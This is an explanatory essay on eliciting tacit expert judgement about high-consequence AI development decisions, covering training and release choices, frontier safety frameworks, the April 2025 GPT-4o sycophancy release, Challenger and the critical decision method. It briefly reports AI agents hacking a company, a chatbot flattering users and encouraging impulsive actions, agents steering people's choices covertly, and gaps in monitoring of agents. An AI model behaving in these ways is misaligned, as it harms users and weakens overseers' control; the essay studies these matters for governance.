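# Eliciting tacit expert judgement about high-consequence decisions in AI development

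## High-consequence decisions in AI development and why they are hard to list

Expert elicitation means drawing knowledge or estimates out of experts by a set procedure, such as a structured interview or a series of cases to rate. (Engineers who evaluate AI models also use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show everything it can do.) An expert here is someone whose judgement rests on long practice at the task in question, whatever their job title. Much of the knowledge experts use is tacit, meaning that they have not stated it and may be unable to state it fully. A cue is a piece of information that changes how an expert reads a situation, such as an odd bend in a training curve or a tester's passing remark about a model's tone.

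Companies that build advanced AI models make many decisions where a mistake would be severe or hard to undo. Written policies cover some of these decisions, and experienced staff use their judgement for the rest. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, it would help to know which choices these are, but there is no agreed list.

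### From the first training run to later updates

A model starts with pre-training, in which the company feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and other data, usually for weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the network predicts well what comes next. Before this starts, somebody has to decide how much compute (chip time) to commit, which data to use, and whether the company's security is good enough for the resulting model. Approving or stopping a step like this is a go/no-go decision, and companies sometimes say no. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Smaller approvals happen inside the research groups. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to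 January* reported that Anthropic assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety before it builds them into training.

Once a run is under way, staff monitor it and choose whether to intervene, go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or continue. This work depends on tacit knowledge. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring large runs as a matter of heuristics and on-the-fly interventions.

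Post-training turns the raw network into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Changing the reward signal, sometimes with a few lines of code, changes what the model learns to do. Other decisions concern scale. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, recommends more broadly that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier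 run of this kind, meaning a run that trains one of the most capable models. Because a run continues unless somebody stops it, letting it continue is also a decision, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one.

Throughout development, staff decide what to test, what counts as a pass, and whether a strange result justifies a delay. One such decision can trigger several others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and then extended a rule about pausing suspicious activity to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

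Internal deployment comes next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Much of the use is by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's count of roughly 30,000 agents working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. People decide what those agents may do without asking and how closely to monitor them. Reducing the monitoring can look like a routine way to save compute. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the model activity it covers.

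Public release is the decision that outsiders see. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. After a release, the company keeps adjusting the model's behaviour and safeguards, and eventually retires the model.

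The stages of AI development are less distinct in practice than on paper. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI considered sorting the work by pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model), but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code recur in all three and real training does not split so neatly. Company reviews use a coarser division. OpenAI distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. This requirement does not cover a change to the reward signal in the middle of the research stage.

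Two groups have published examples of the decisions they regard as consequential. The table sets their examples beside cases that became public in 2026.

| Decision | Pistillo and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Public case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a pre-training run | Named | Named | Anthropic moves its next run to January |
| Scaling up a run or experiment | Named | Named | OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
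| Dividing compute among teams | – | Named | – |
| Changing the reward signal | – | – | – |
| Choosing the checkpoint to build on | Named | – | – |
| Deploying a model inside the company | Named | Named, as deployment | Anthropic pushes back one model's full internal deployment |
| Widening AI agents' permissions | Separate measure | Separate measure | OpenAI restores code execution after checking workloads one by one |
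| Weakening the monitoring of agents | Named | – | – |
| Shutting down agents or a run | Named | – | OpenAI stops a run after a monitoring alert |
| Releasing a model to the public | Named | Named, as deployment | Anthropic pauses general release |
| Making a small update to a released model | – | – | – |
| Retiring or replacing a model | Named | – | – |

Both groups were giving examples, so a gap in the table means only that they did not name the decision. Pistillo and colleagues do mention the supply of reward signals, but as part of "work execution", which they think companies have almost entirely handed to AI agents. A choice that shapes what a model tends to pursue can therefore be classed as execution and not be treated as a decision.

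### What makes a decision high-consequence

Pistillo and colleagues call a go/no-go decision "consequential" if a mistake in it would do severe damage or would be difficult to undo. That is a good core, though the "or" lets in a lot. Once pre-training has begun, a company cannot easily change the scheme that cuts text into units for the model, but a poor scheme mostly costs money. The definition sorts cases better with four parts:

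- Severity: how bad the effects would be if the decision were wrong.
- Reversibility: whether anyone could undo those effects, which is a stricter test than whether anyone could withdraw the change.
- Exposure: how many people the effects would reach.
- Noticing: the chance that somebody spots the error while undoing it still helps.

Similar ideas appear in related work. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in industries whose harms resemble those of AI in velocity, scale and irreversibility. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists criteria for priority risks, which include that the harm be severe and that it be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning too fast to respond to or impossible to repair.

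The four parts deliberately leave out the probability that the decision is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows a safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. By that definition, a decision that engineers almost always get right carries little risk, but it may still belong on a list of decisions to track. The wording of the question to staff matters, because "which decisions are risky?" and "which decisions would be terrible to get wrong?" are likely to produce different lists.

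For harms that build up over time, a crude formula shows how the parts combine:

harm ≈ *h* × *n* × *t*

Here *h* is the average harm per exposed person per day, *n* is the number of people exposed, and *t* is the number of days until somebody notices and reverses the change. Good monitoring shortens *t*. The formula fails for harms that happen all at once. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), noticing an hour later does not get them back, so the harm has to be judged by its severity and reversibility alone.

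Even where monitoring works, *t* has several parts. Pistillo and colleagues separate the time from an agent's action to an automated alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large number of alerts can make the delay much longer. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week. At that pace, they would need 100 weeks to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably speed up in an emergency.

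### A small change with a very large audience

An engineer might adjust the reward signal to make a chatbot with 400 million weekly users slightly more agreeable. The change is small, it passes the usual tests, and the company could restore the old version within a day. To the engineer, the decision would look routine if judged only on severity and reversibility.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that each week the new manner leads to serious harm for one user in 100,000, for example by encouraging them to stop taking a medicine. With 400 million weekly users, that is 4,000 people a week. A week's trial with 5,000 users would produce an average of 0.05 cases, so the testers would almost certainly see none. Restoring the old version would prevent new cases but would not help the people already harmed. The change belongs on the list because it reaches so many people and the harm is unlikely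 to be noticed in time. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days, was a change of roughly this kind.

Reach alone does not put a decision on the list. If it did, every change to a popular product would qualify, and the list would be useless. A change that slows the chatbot down also reaches 400 million people, but the company would see the slowdown on its dashboards within minutes. The agreeable chatbot stays on the list because its harm is serious, spread across many people, and slow to show up in anything the company measures.

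A second way to handle the case is to examine the rule that determines which updates may skip the full release review. Adopting that rule was a single decision, somebody presumably signed it, and an error in it would repeat with every update it lets through. A workable list probably needs to include both individual decisions and the rules that sort decisions into routine and exceptional.

### Setting direction and authorising steps

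Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making in AI research into two functions. Direction-setting is deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation is approving consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a costly pre-training run or weaken oversight of AI agents. They separate the two because they are tracking "handoff", the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, and the two functions can pass to agents at different speeds.

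Humans currently authorise these decisions. On one reading of public sources, that authority rests with chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of companies' scaling policies, and safety and security committees. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI has since said it will rewrite that framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, so it can scrutinise decisions that others make.

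Humans still choose the broad directions of AI research, but AI systems are taking over some of the narrower choices. Anthropic reports that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. A model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. In one Anthropic project, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

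Formal approval can also hide who made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. An executive who signs off on a training run may be approving a judgement that an engineer or an AI agent made days earlier when preparing the options.

The kind of decision affects whom to ask. Authorisations tend to leave a trace, such as a meeting or a signature, so an outsider could draw up a first list of them from company documents. Direction-setting is spread over many small choices that people may not remember as decisions, and the same is true of the calls an engineer makes while watching a run.

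### Who should say which decisions to track

Pistillo and colleagues observe that nobody outside AI companies knows which go/no-go decisions the companies reserve for humans, and they want the companies to disclose them. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, without saying which. Chan and colleagues, who propose surveying staff on how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, put identifying those decisions first among the remaining work. Epoch AI's task list includes choices such as whether to commit large amounts of compute to a project. But as Pistillo and colleagues point out, the list does not mark which choices are critical to safety, and it omits some obvious candidates, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

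These decisions are hard to list partly because people have not agreed on what they are trying to prevent. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in frontier AI risk management. Even a single company can use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's other framework may define it differently. Secrecy also makes these decisions harder to list. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it would probably reveal a company's strategy, and the public knows very little about internal deployment.

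Someone still has to list these decisions. Executives know which ones they sign off on. Outside researchers can reason backwards from the disasters they fear, which is more or less how the existing lists were made. Engineers are better placed to name the decisions that never reach executives for approval, such as changing a reward or ignoring an odd training curve, and they may also know which of these have nearly gone wrong. Asking engineers for a list may not be enough, because people asked what matters in their work can easily repeat what the written policy already covers.

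## How engineers' tacit judgement differs from written release policy

A release policy is a company's written rules on which tests, thresholds and approvals a model needs before people use it. The engineers who work under one also know things it leaves out. It helps to know why a given piece of this knowledge is missing, because some of it would be easy to add if anybody asked for it, while some would be very hard.

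### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which most people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical study of the term, quotes the line from Polanyi's 1967 book.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, distinguished between knowing a thing by attending to it and knowing it by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on a stream of small muscular corrections. What people rely on is tacit to the extent that they cannot say what it is. Switching attention to it tends to spoil the performance, as when a batter looks at the bat and misses the ball.

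People can also be wrong about what they are relying on. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants learned to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they named the wrong ones. An engineer who senses that a training run is going badly may likewise be responding to a real cue while sincerely reporting a different one.

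Polanyi thought people could make some of this tacit knowledge explicit by attending to the details. He mentions a file of 550 slides of facial features from which British police had witnesses assemble a likeness. A witness who could not describe a suspect's chin might still recognise one like it. Elicitation methods also rely on recognition. An interviewer takes an expert back to a particular incident or case and asks what stands out, which is easier to answer than a request for a general rule. Psychologists call fast expert choices based on this kind of recognition "recognition-primed decisions". The police treated the finished picture as one clue among others, and an expert's list of cues probably deserves similar treatment.

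### What an interview can reach

The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it is tacit. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational: nobody has said it, for no deep reason. Perhaps it is a secret, or the person who knows it does not realise that somebody else needs it.
- Somatic: it sits in the body and brain, like balance on a bicycle. Science can explain it in principle, but the person who has it usually cannot.
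- Collective: it depends on belonging to a community. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf may be and still be acceptable takes someone who shares the customers' way of life.

All three kinds of tacit knowledge have rough equivalents in AI development. An engineer may know that a certain dip in the training curve usually means a faulty network switch, and may never have mentioned it because nobody asked. This is relational knowledge, which an interview can draw out directly, a piece at a time. A tester who has read many thousands of a model's replies may notice that their rhythm has changed before she can say how. This is closer to somatic knowledge. An interview can establish when she noticed the change and which replies she was reading, but identifying what she reacted to may take an experiment, such as having her rate many replies that differ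 in known ways.

Whether a reply is warm or fawning depends mostly on how people in a particular society talk to one another, and the answer changes over time. An interviewer can collect verdicts and examples from people who can tell the difference, but Collins thinks nobody can turn their judgement into a complete set of rules, at least "as far as we can foresee". A policy could therefore require a competent person to check a model's tone, but it could not fully specify what to look for.

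Collins also warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. So when an engineer says "I just know", an interviewer cannot tell which kind is involved. It makes sense to assume at first that the engineer could explain the knowledge but hasn't yet, and to keep asking.

Interviews cannot uncover some of what makes a team successful, because nobody on the team knows it. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no scientist had succeeded using written sources alone. Success depended partly on the electrical behaviour of a wire at the top of the device. The early builders got it right by copying existing designs with short wires, without knowing why short wires worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is hardly tacit *knowledge*, since apparently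 nobody knew anything about the wire. The objection seems right. An AI team may similarly keep a setting across training runs because earlier runs with it went well. Asking the team will not reveal that the setting matters, though comparing teams that use different settings might.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct but dated evidence of how machine-learning engineers pass on what they know. It draws on interviews with 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022, before AI agents did much of this work. One described new colleagues who panicked during their first two turns on call because they did not know where to look. The company had them shadow an experienced engineer "until they know the patterns". Others reported that when the engineer who had set the limits for a data check left, the successor struggled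 to interpret them. The reasons for those limits were probably relational knowledge, which an hour's conversation before the engineer left could have preserved.

### What a release policy contains

The most detailed public policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models. A typical framework sets a capability threshold for each of a few risk areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It describes the evaluations that show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards the company must then have in place, and who approves the next step.

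Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025). The table gives examples from those frameworks, with the question each example leaves to someone's judgement.

| Part of the policy | Example from the assessed frameworks | Question left open |
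|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | OpenAI: AI delivers a "generational" model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | What counts as a generation? |
| Harm threshold | xAI: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of attack | How likely must the harm be? |
| Evaluation schedule | Naver: every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | Sixfold on which measure? |
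| Safeguards | Meta: reduce the risk to "moderate levels" | What is moderate? |
| Approver | Anthropic: a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions | How much weight should a colleague's doubt get? |
| Halting | xAI: "may" temporarily shut a system down if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Who decides that they are? |

The companies are most specific about procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on having a protocol for go/no-go decisions. They are much vaguer about the criteria for those decisions, and eight scored 10% or less on stating their capability thresholds in numbers. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

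These scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more in practice than it publishes, or less. Their benchmark is also deliberately ambitious, and the assessment closed before Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026. But the low scores still show how much of a release decision an outsider could not predict from the written rules.

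### Where judgement enters

Some decisions fall outside the policy. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk it had not already identified. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that it be measurable, so a harm that engineers sense but cannot yet measure may not qualify. Anthropic's policy, as assessed, let staff report breaches anonymously, but an engineer who thinks a compliant release is a mistake has no breach to report. NVIDIA's framework comes closest to an exception, because it provides for interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs.

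Day-to-day engineering has many more such cases. None of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed reported a scientific procedure for deciding how often to retrain a model, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another recalled that somebody had swapped two variables when changing the training code. Training accuracy was high, so no test would have flagged the mistake, and the team found it only because a colleague happened to read the code with some curiosity. It is hard to imagine a written rule that would have required that curiosity.

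Judgement also enters where a policy applies but leaves a term open. Several companies use thresholds like "meaningful uplift", meaning that a model gives real help to someone trying to cause harm. If novices with the model completed 30% more steps of a dangerous task than novices without it, two careful people could disagree about whether that was meaningful. Replacing the phrase with a number would settle the immediate disagreement, but someone would have to choose the number. An engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study said that rules for triggering alerts did not exist because "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the levels at which an alert should fire, and not because the infrastructure was difficult. Another ignored most alerts and said that 90% needed no immediate action. Experienced engineers still preferred looking through the alerts to silencing them, because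 they learned something about the system even from false alarms.

Open-ended wording helps a company avoid committing to a precise threshold two years ahead that may turn out to be wrong, and Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. But phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell afterwards whether anybody used judgement or simply did what was convenient.

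Finally, the measures can conflict. Policies tend to list several tests without ranking them, and an engineer who manages advertising models told Shankar and colleagues that even very experienced people question the choice of metrics "like a dozen times". A policy may also include a consideration that conflicts with its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to judge whether their safeguards were adequate by comparison with what competitors do, so a rival's careless release could become a reason to relax a requirement. The best-documented conflict between measures was about how a chatbot behaved towards its users.

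### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. A further update that month made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its fullest account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, a week after the release.

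The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

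OpenAI then reviewed the updated model. Results were generally good on its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

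Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". These testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written principles for model behaviour well. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. These users seemed to like the new version.

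OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update, despite good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

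OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Behavioural issues, including personality, deception and unreliability, could now block a release. The company committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The new commitment still leaves much to judgement because it does not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to outweigh good quantitative results.

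### What the testers noticed and what they did not name

According to OpenAI, the testers noticed that the model's tone had changed and that something about its behaviour was slightly wrong. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, even though people at the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any tester predicting how the new tone would affect a user who was angry or unwell.

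Describing the problem more specifically could have changed the decision. "The tone is off" sounds like a matter of taste, which a manager can reasonably set aside when users seem happy. But somebody can test the claim "it agrees with people when they are wrong" in an afternoon, by giving the model fifty false statements and counting how many it endorses. The tester might have got from the first remark to the second if someone had asked which reply bothered them, what the old version would have written, and who the difference could harm.

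The claim would also have cast doubt on the A/B test, the most persuasive evidence for launching. The test mostly measured what people liked, and people tend to like agreement, so the model's excessive agreement could raise its score. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have been more confident in the result but would still have misinterpreted it.

In another account, the episode is less about tacit knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, according to which the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users of that version came back more often. The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes an earlier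 sign in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Some testers may have used the word without it reaching the formal record, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague. If the newspaper is right, better interviewing would not have helped much, because the testers had already said what was wrong. The obstacle would have been a process that did not oblige managers to act on the warning. Either way, OpenAI gave quantitative results more weight than the testers' view. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic.

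### The Challenger launch decision

Engineers can also lose this argument when they know exactly what worries them. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Unusual cold was forecast, and they feared it would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas through. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

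Their evidence was suggestive but limited. After that coldest launch, they had found soot beyond one of the seals, a sign that gas had escaped. But they had also found soot after a launch at 75°F, which made it hard to show that cold was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen the parts and argued that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker. NASA's managers pressed for data. Boisjoly later testified that he could not quantify his concern when asked, but knew that the conditions were "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

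In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers shared a culture in which technical arguments had to rest on quantified evidence. Thiokol's case was weak by that standard, and observations like the colour of the soot counted for little. She also argued that the same people had come to treat O-ring damage as an acceptable risk over several years, one flight at a time, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

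Boisjoly explained his concern much more specifically than OpenAI's testers did, going by the company's account of them. He could name the part, the mechanism and the cue, and his team proposed a limit, but they had no number linking temperature to failure. Eliciting what an engineer knows will therefore not change a decision if the people deciding accept only measurements.

Both decisions also rested on the assumption that people with doubts had to prove them. Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they would have had to show it was safe. OpenAI asked whether the testers' doubts were enough to stop a release that otherwise looked good. It could have asked whether the evaluations were enough to dismiss those doubts, and the answer would have been no, because none of the evaluations measured sycophancy.

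### Should unexplained unease hold up a release?

A company has good reason to let an unexplained objection delay a release. If some expert knowledge is tacit, a rule that counts only explained objections will exclude part of it, possibly the part that the company's tests do not cover. Waiting a week also tends to do less harm than a bad release, and is easier to undo. Other industries have found it workable to let one person halt an operation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point to the poll before a rocket launch, in which a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, and to the "andon cord", which any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment.

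Both examples support the argument a little less well than they seem to. Someone polled before a launch usually has a defined system to watch and criteria to apply, and a worker who pulls the cord can usually point to the defect. A tester who says that a model feels wrong may have no criteria to apply and no specific defect to point to.

One objection to letting a tester veto a release without giving a reason is that nobody can check why she did it. She might dislike the new version because she worked on the old one, because it makes a rival team look good, or because she is used to a drier style. The problem is worse for judgements about tone, because they draw on collective knowledge, which belongs to a particular community. A tone that feels off to a few model designers at one company may seem ordinarily friendly to users in another country. A veto without reasons would also add to the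 discretion that Stelling and colleagues criticise, and the company could then approve releases on a feeling as well as block them.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. Challenger and GPT-4o are well known because the doubters turned out to be right, while launches where engineers were uneasy and nothing went wrong are rarely written about. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If they object whenever they feel uneasy, they will object to 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones. An update they object to then has about a 17% chance of being faulty, compared with 5% for updates overall, but 19 of the 23 objections are false alarms.

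Holding all 23 updates makes sense if catching a fault prevents more than about five times the harm done by delaying a sound update (19 sound updates divided by 4 faulty ones is 4.75). This condition seems easy to meet when the possible harm is serious and the hold only delays a chatbot's new personality by a week. It is much less clear for an indefinite ban on a major model, particularly as no company has published how often its testers' unease proves justified. That rate would also depend on the task, since intuition deserves most trust where people have had long practice with quick and clear feedback.

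The best reply to the objection is to let unease trigger a short hold and to hold whoever ends it accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision have a named owner and a record of who challenged it beforehand and how the owner answered. A supervisor would see the challengers' names but the public would not, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. Any later review would judge the decision by what people knew at the time. A warning that the owner answered in writing would count as a defence, even if the release went badly.

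Under such a rule, the tester can delay the release briefly, perhaps for three working days, without having to win the argument that day. In that time a colleague can ask her for the replies that bothered her, show them to other testers without saying which version produced each one, and build a quick test if a pattern appears. If nothing turns up, the decision owner may release the model and sign for it. Over time, the records would show how often each kind of unease was justified, which neither side of this argument currently knows.

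The three-day hold could become a formality if everyone simply waited for it to end. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a similar failure in organisations that log a challenge only after making the decision, so the record shows dissent that could not have changed anything. Whether the hold avoids this depends a good deal on what the colleague asks, because a tester who could answer a plain "why?" would probably have explained herself already.

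## The critical decision method, step by step

The critical decision method is an interview that takes an expert back through one real, non-routine incident and asks set questions about each decision in it. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) report that they asked what the person had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment. They never simply asked why somebody had acted, because they did not want people to speculate about their motives.

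### From critical incidents to fire commanders

The critical decision method builds on the critical incident technique. During the Second World War, the psychologist John Flanagan studied what separated effective from ineffective behaviour among US military airmen. In *The critical incident technique*, Flanagan (1954) turned this work into a general procedure for collecting accounts of specific things people had done, where their purpose was fairly clear and the consequences were definite. The procedure became a common tool for analysing jobs, and *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* describes it as a way to capture how employees interpret their work settings. These accounts show what somebody did and how it turned out, but they can easily leave out what the person noticed beforehand, which the critical decision method is meant to recover.

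The newer method came out of a study for the US Army, which wanted to know how experienced people decide under extreme time pressure. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. Nearly all the incidents were fires; the others were two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when a different course of action was possible. By the officers' own estimates, about 78% of these decisions took less than a minute.

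Klein and colleagues found signs that an officer had weighed one option against another in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80%, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. Many officers did not feel that they had made a decision at all. The researchers had expected officers to compare two options, since there was no time to compare many. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but officers compared options even less than it predicted.

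The 80% figure may overstate how often experts rely on recognition for hard decisions, because the first study counted trivial decisions too. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) reports a second study of fire commanders that counted only non-routine decisions about command. Recognition accounted for 58% of the experts' decisions and 46% of the novices'. Among design engineers working on difficult cases without time pressure, it accounted for 60%. So recognition is common well beyond emergencies, but experts sometimes compare options, particularly when the problem is hard.

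### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein and his colleagues built these findings into the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced person first recognises a situation as typical of a kind they know. They then have a sense of which goals are achievable, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, distinguish three forms, which differ in how much the person thinks about the usual action before taking it.

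In the automatic form, the person takes the usual action straight away. For example, a commander realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls for more crews.

In the verified form, the person has time to imagine the action before taking it. One rescue commander found a driver unconscious in a crashed car whose doors would not open. His crew shouted for hydraulic cutters, the standard tool, but he had noticed that the roof supports had snapped. He pictured the crew pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out, ran through the scene at least twice, and then gave the order, which worked.

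The serial form applies when the imagined action fails. In one case, a woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander thought of a standard rescue harness but rejected it because it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have put everyone at risk. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and sent for it. He considered the four options one after another, in less than a minute, without comparing any two of them.

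The ladder belt was a poor choice because these belts are sized for firefighters in heavy coats. The woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below, and the commander realised afterwards that he should have used a rope. Recognition can quickly supply a workable first idea, but not necessarily a good one. The researchers were studying how commanders decided rather than whether they were right.

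If, as in this model, the action follows from how the expert reads the situation, most of the expertise lies in the reading. An interviewer who begins with "what options did you consider?" will often hear "none" and may conclude that there was nothing to find. Klein and colleagues give the example of a commander who ordered his crew off a roof that was about to collapse. Anyone can learn to get off a roof that is about to collapse, but it is hard to know when one is about to, so the interviewer has to ask about cues first.

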